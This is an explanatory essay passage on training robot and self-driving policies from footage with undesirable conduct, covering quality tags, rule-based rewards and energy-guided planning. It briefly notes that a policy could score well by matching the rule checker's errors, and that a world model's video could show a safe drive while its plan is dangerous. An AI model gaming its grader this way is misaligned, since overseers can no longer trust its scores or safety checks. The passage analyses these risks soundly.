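P(good | c, x) is the probability that a clip showing conduct c in context x is tagged "good". If reviewers tag 10% of the grape-eating clips and 95% of the others as "good", asking for good conduct reduces grape eating from 20% to 2.6%.

A filter with the same error rates gave the same figure. Tags have an advantage over filtering because the model still trains on the bad clips, so it can learn what a shop looks like and how staff react to theft. But training on those clips also leaves the model able to behave badly, and anyone who can change the tag can ask for that behavior.

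Tagging has already been tried on text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences while a language model learns from internet text, which includes insults, private information and faulty code. Tagging, which the paper calls conditional training, did well at both satisfying the preferences and preserving the model's abilities, and none of the other methods beat it on both. It also satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary training followed by correction, which the paper describes as "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior".

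Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the procedure. A scoring program rates each sentence or line of the training text. Those that reach a threshold score get a "good" marker in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" marker. To generate text, the user starts with the good marker. People don't have to read the whole dataset, but the result depends on how well the scoring program represents what they want.

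Robot researchers now use similar tags. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) describes a robot policy that learns from mixed demonstrations, each paired with a short text about the action's estimated quality. When in use, the policy is prompted for high quality. According to *ALIGN* (2026), the robot model π*0.6 similarly turns differences between learned scores into positive or negative conditions.

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared tags with filtering and weighting on the same 5,000 demonstrations, recorded by people controlling a simulated robot. A program rated each demonstration from 1 to 5, and the team gave the policy a rating of 5 whenever they ran it. They then trained each policy further on 24 test tasks and measured its success rate.

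| Robot model | Success with plain imitation | Success with quality tags |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% |

These figures are for tags that rate whole demonstrations, the type that performed best. The gain for π0.5 is small enough to be due to chance, even with 1,200 trials. For X-VLA, filtering out the worse half of the data beat tagging in all four comparisons. So tags can help, but not consistently more than deleting the weaker examples.

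"Quality" in this study means steady progress toward the goal. The program scored each demonstration by the share of time the robot's hand spent approaching the object or moving it to the right place. Three people independently marked the unproductive parts of 50 demonstrations, and their judgments correlated moderately with the program's scores (0.53).

That definition could penalize good manners. A robot that paused to let a shopper pass would make no progress while it waited, so the program would give it a lower score than one that pushed ahead. The tags reflect how someone who wants the task done quickly would judge the robot's conduct. To tag for the approval of bystanders, a developer would have to ask them or use a model that had learned about manners from text.

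Internet video also lacks the information behind these scores. The simulator tracks exactly where each object is and when the robot touches it. A program scoring a clip of a shop would have to judge the conduct from the picture and sound, and the models tested on television scenes in VideoNorms made many mistakes in such judgments. As with filters, even a low error rate would be a serious problem if the approved conduct were rare.

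### Rules and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The developer can design the scoring to penalize conduct even if it is common in the footage.

An early large-scale example comes from the self-driving car company Waymo. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of real city driving. They combined imitation with a simple penalty for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. In the most difficult scenarios, the resulting policy collided or left the road over 38% less often than one trained by imitation alone.

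Lu and colleagues note that imitation gives a policy no explicit knowledge of what good driving is. Their reward supplied only a small part of that knowledge. It didn't cover speed limits or red lights, so the policy had to learn those from the drivers it copied. With this approach, engineers only have to write down a few dangers, but the policy still learns violations that are common among those drivers.

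Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, wrote rules from three parts of the UK Highway Code into the reward. These cover safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Under the Code, drivers should adapt their speed to the conditions, but a program needs numbers, so the researchers set their own thresholds for conditions such as wet roads and poor visibility. The reward therefore measures approval by the Highway Code's standards as the researchers interpreted them.

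The policy first learned to imitate about 20,000 examples of simulated driving. In the second stage, it proposed four actions for each scene. One program read the camera image and noted facts such as a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross. Another estimated where the car would be a moment later and checked which rules the action would break. The reward was

R = (1/n) Σ s + 0.05 · m/n − ‖a − a*‖²

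Here n is the number of rules that apply to the scene and m is the number the action satisfies. Each s is 1 for a satisfied rule and −1 for a broken one. The last term penalizes the difference between the proposed action a and the demonstrated action a*, which keeps the policy close to the driving it copied.

| Test | Imitation alone | Best version with rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
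| Giving way when required | 0% | 100% |
| Following distance, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.6% |

The policy trained by imitation alone passed 92.9% of the checks even though it never gave way when it should have. A policy can score well on average while always breaking a rule that seldom applies. Following distance improved least, perhaps because it depends on what other vehicles do.

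The demonstrations came from an automated agent in the CARLA simulator, so these results don't show what a model learns by copying people. Dagda and colleagues describe this agent as following a route and reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead. If nobody had programmed it to slow down for a pedestrian waiting at the roadside, a policy that copied it would not learn to do so either. The study is a clear example of a policy inheriting its teacher's omissions, but a policy that copied human drivers would inherit different ones.

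The first stage also produced a poor imitator, whose throttle commands differed from the demonstrations by an average of 47% of the full range. The second stage reduced this to 19%. That stage's reward also encouraged imitation, so some of the improvement in obeying the rules may have come from copying the agent more accurately. When the team omitted the give-way rule from the reward, the violation rate for that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%. But it rose to 5.4% when they kept that rule and omitted the speed rule, so the rules don't seem to have worked independently.

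The icy-road figure also calls for caution. The team reports collecting its data in clear and rainy weather, so the vision model that labeled the road surface in each image may have mistaken some wet roads for icy ones. The same rule checker supplied the reward and graded the results, so a policy could score well by matching the checker's errors. The team also tested the policy only on recorded images, so it never had to deal with the results of its own braking.

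Despite these problems, the study shows the main advantage of rules when forbidden conduct is common, which is that they don't require any examples of drivers obeying them. A reward for coming to a full stop could work even if every driver in the footage rolled through the stop sign, as long as the policy sometimes tried stopping and the program could detect the sign.

### Steering a plan as the model generates it

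A developer may want to add a rule to a finished model without training it again. Su, Diermeyer and Lienkamp (2026), in *Is Energy Guidance All You Need?*, tried this with a driving world model that generates a video of the next few seconds and a planned path for the car. The model starts with random noise and removes it in 50 steps. At most of these steps, a formula nudges the path toward what the engineers want:

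x̂′ = x̂ − λ(t) ∇E(x̂)

Here x̂ is the model's current estimate of the finished path. E is a function that is low for wanted paths and high for unwanted ones. ∇E points in the direction in which E rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the path toward lower E. λ(t) sets the strength of this adjustment at each step and is zero at the beginning and end of the process.

The team wrote down a target path in which the car braked as though a slow vehicle were ahead, and E measured how far the plan was from that path. Over 35 clips, the steered plan ended an average of 1.3 meters from the target, compared with 13.6 meters without steering. The method clearly can change a plan. But because E depended on that particular path, the test doesn't show that the car would obey a traffic rule in a situation for which nobody had written the path in advance.

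The generated video did not follow the plan. Its motion differed from that of the unsteered version by about 2% or less, which is within the normal variation between clips. The car was braking in the plan but kept driving in the video. Su and colleagues suspect this happened because their version of the model skips a set of layers that would have processed the video and the path together.

This mismatch would be a serious problem for a system that uses the predicted video to decide whether a plan is safe, because the video would show the car doing something other than what was planned. A plan steered into danger might come with a video of an uneventful drive.

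Engineers can change the steering formula without retraining, but it has to score a path by quantities the program can calculate, such as the distance to the car ahead. It is harder to measure whether a shopper would mind a robot reaching across her basket, so a developer would probably have to train a separate scoring model on people's answers to such questions.

Rules can also conflict. Su and colleagues plan to rank safety first, traffic rules second and comfort third, so a car wouldn't run a red light to keep the ride smooth. But Tesla argues that keeping up with other cars is safer, even when they are speeding. If so, safety would override the speed limit under this ranking, and the engineers would have to decide whether Tesla is right before writing the formula.
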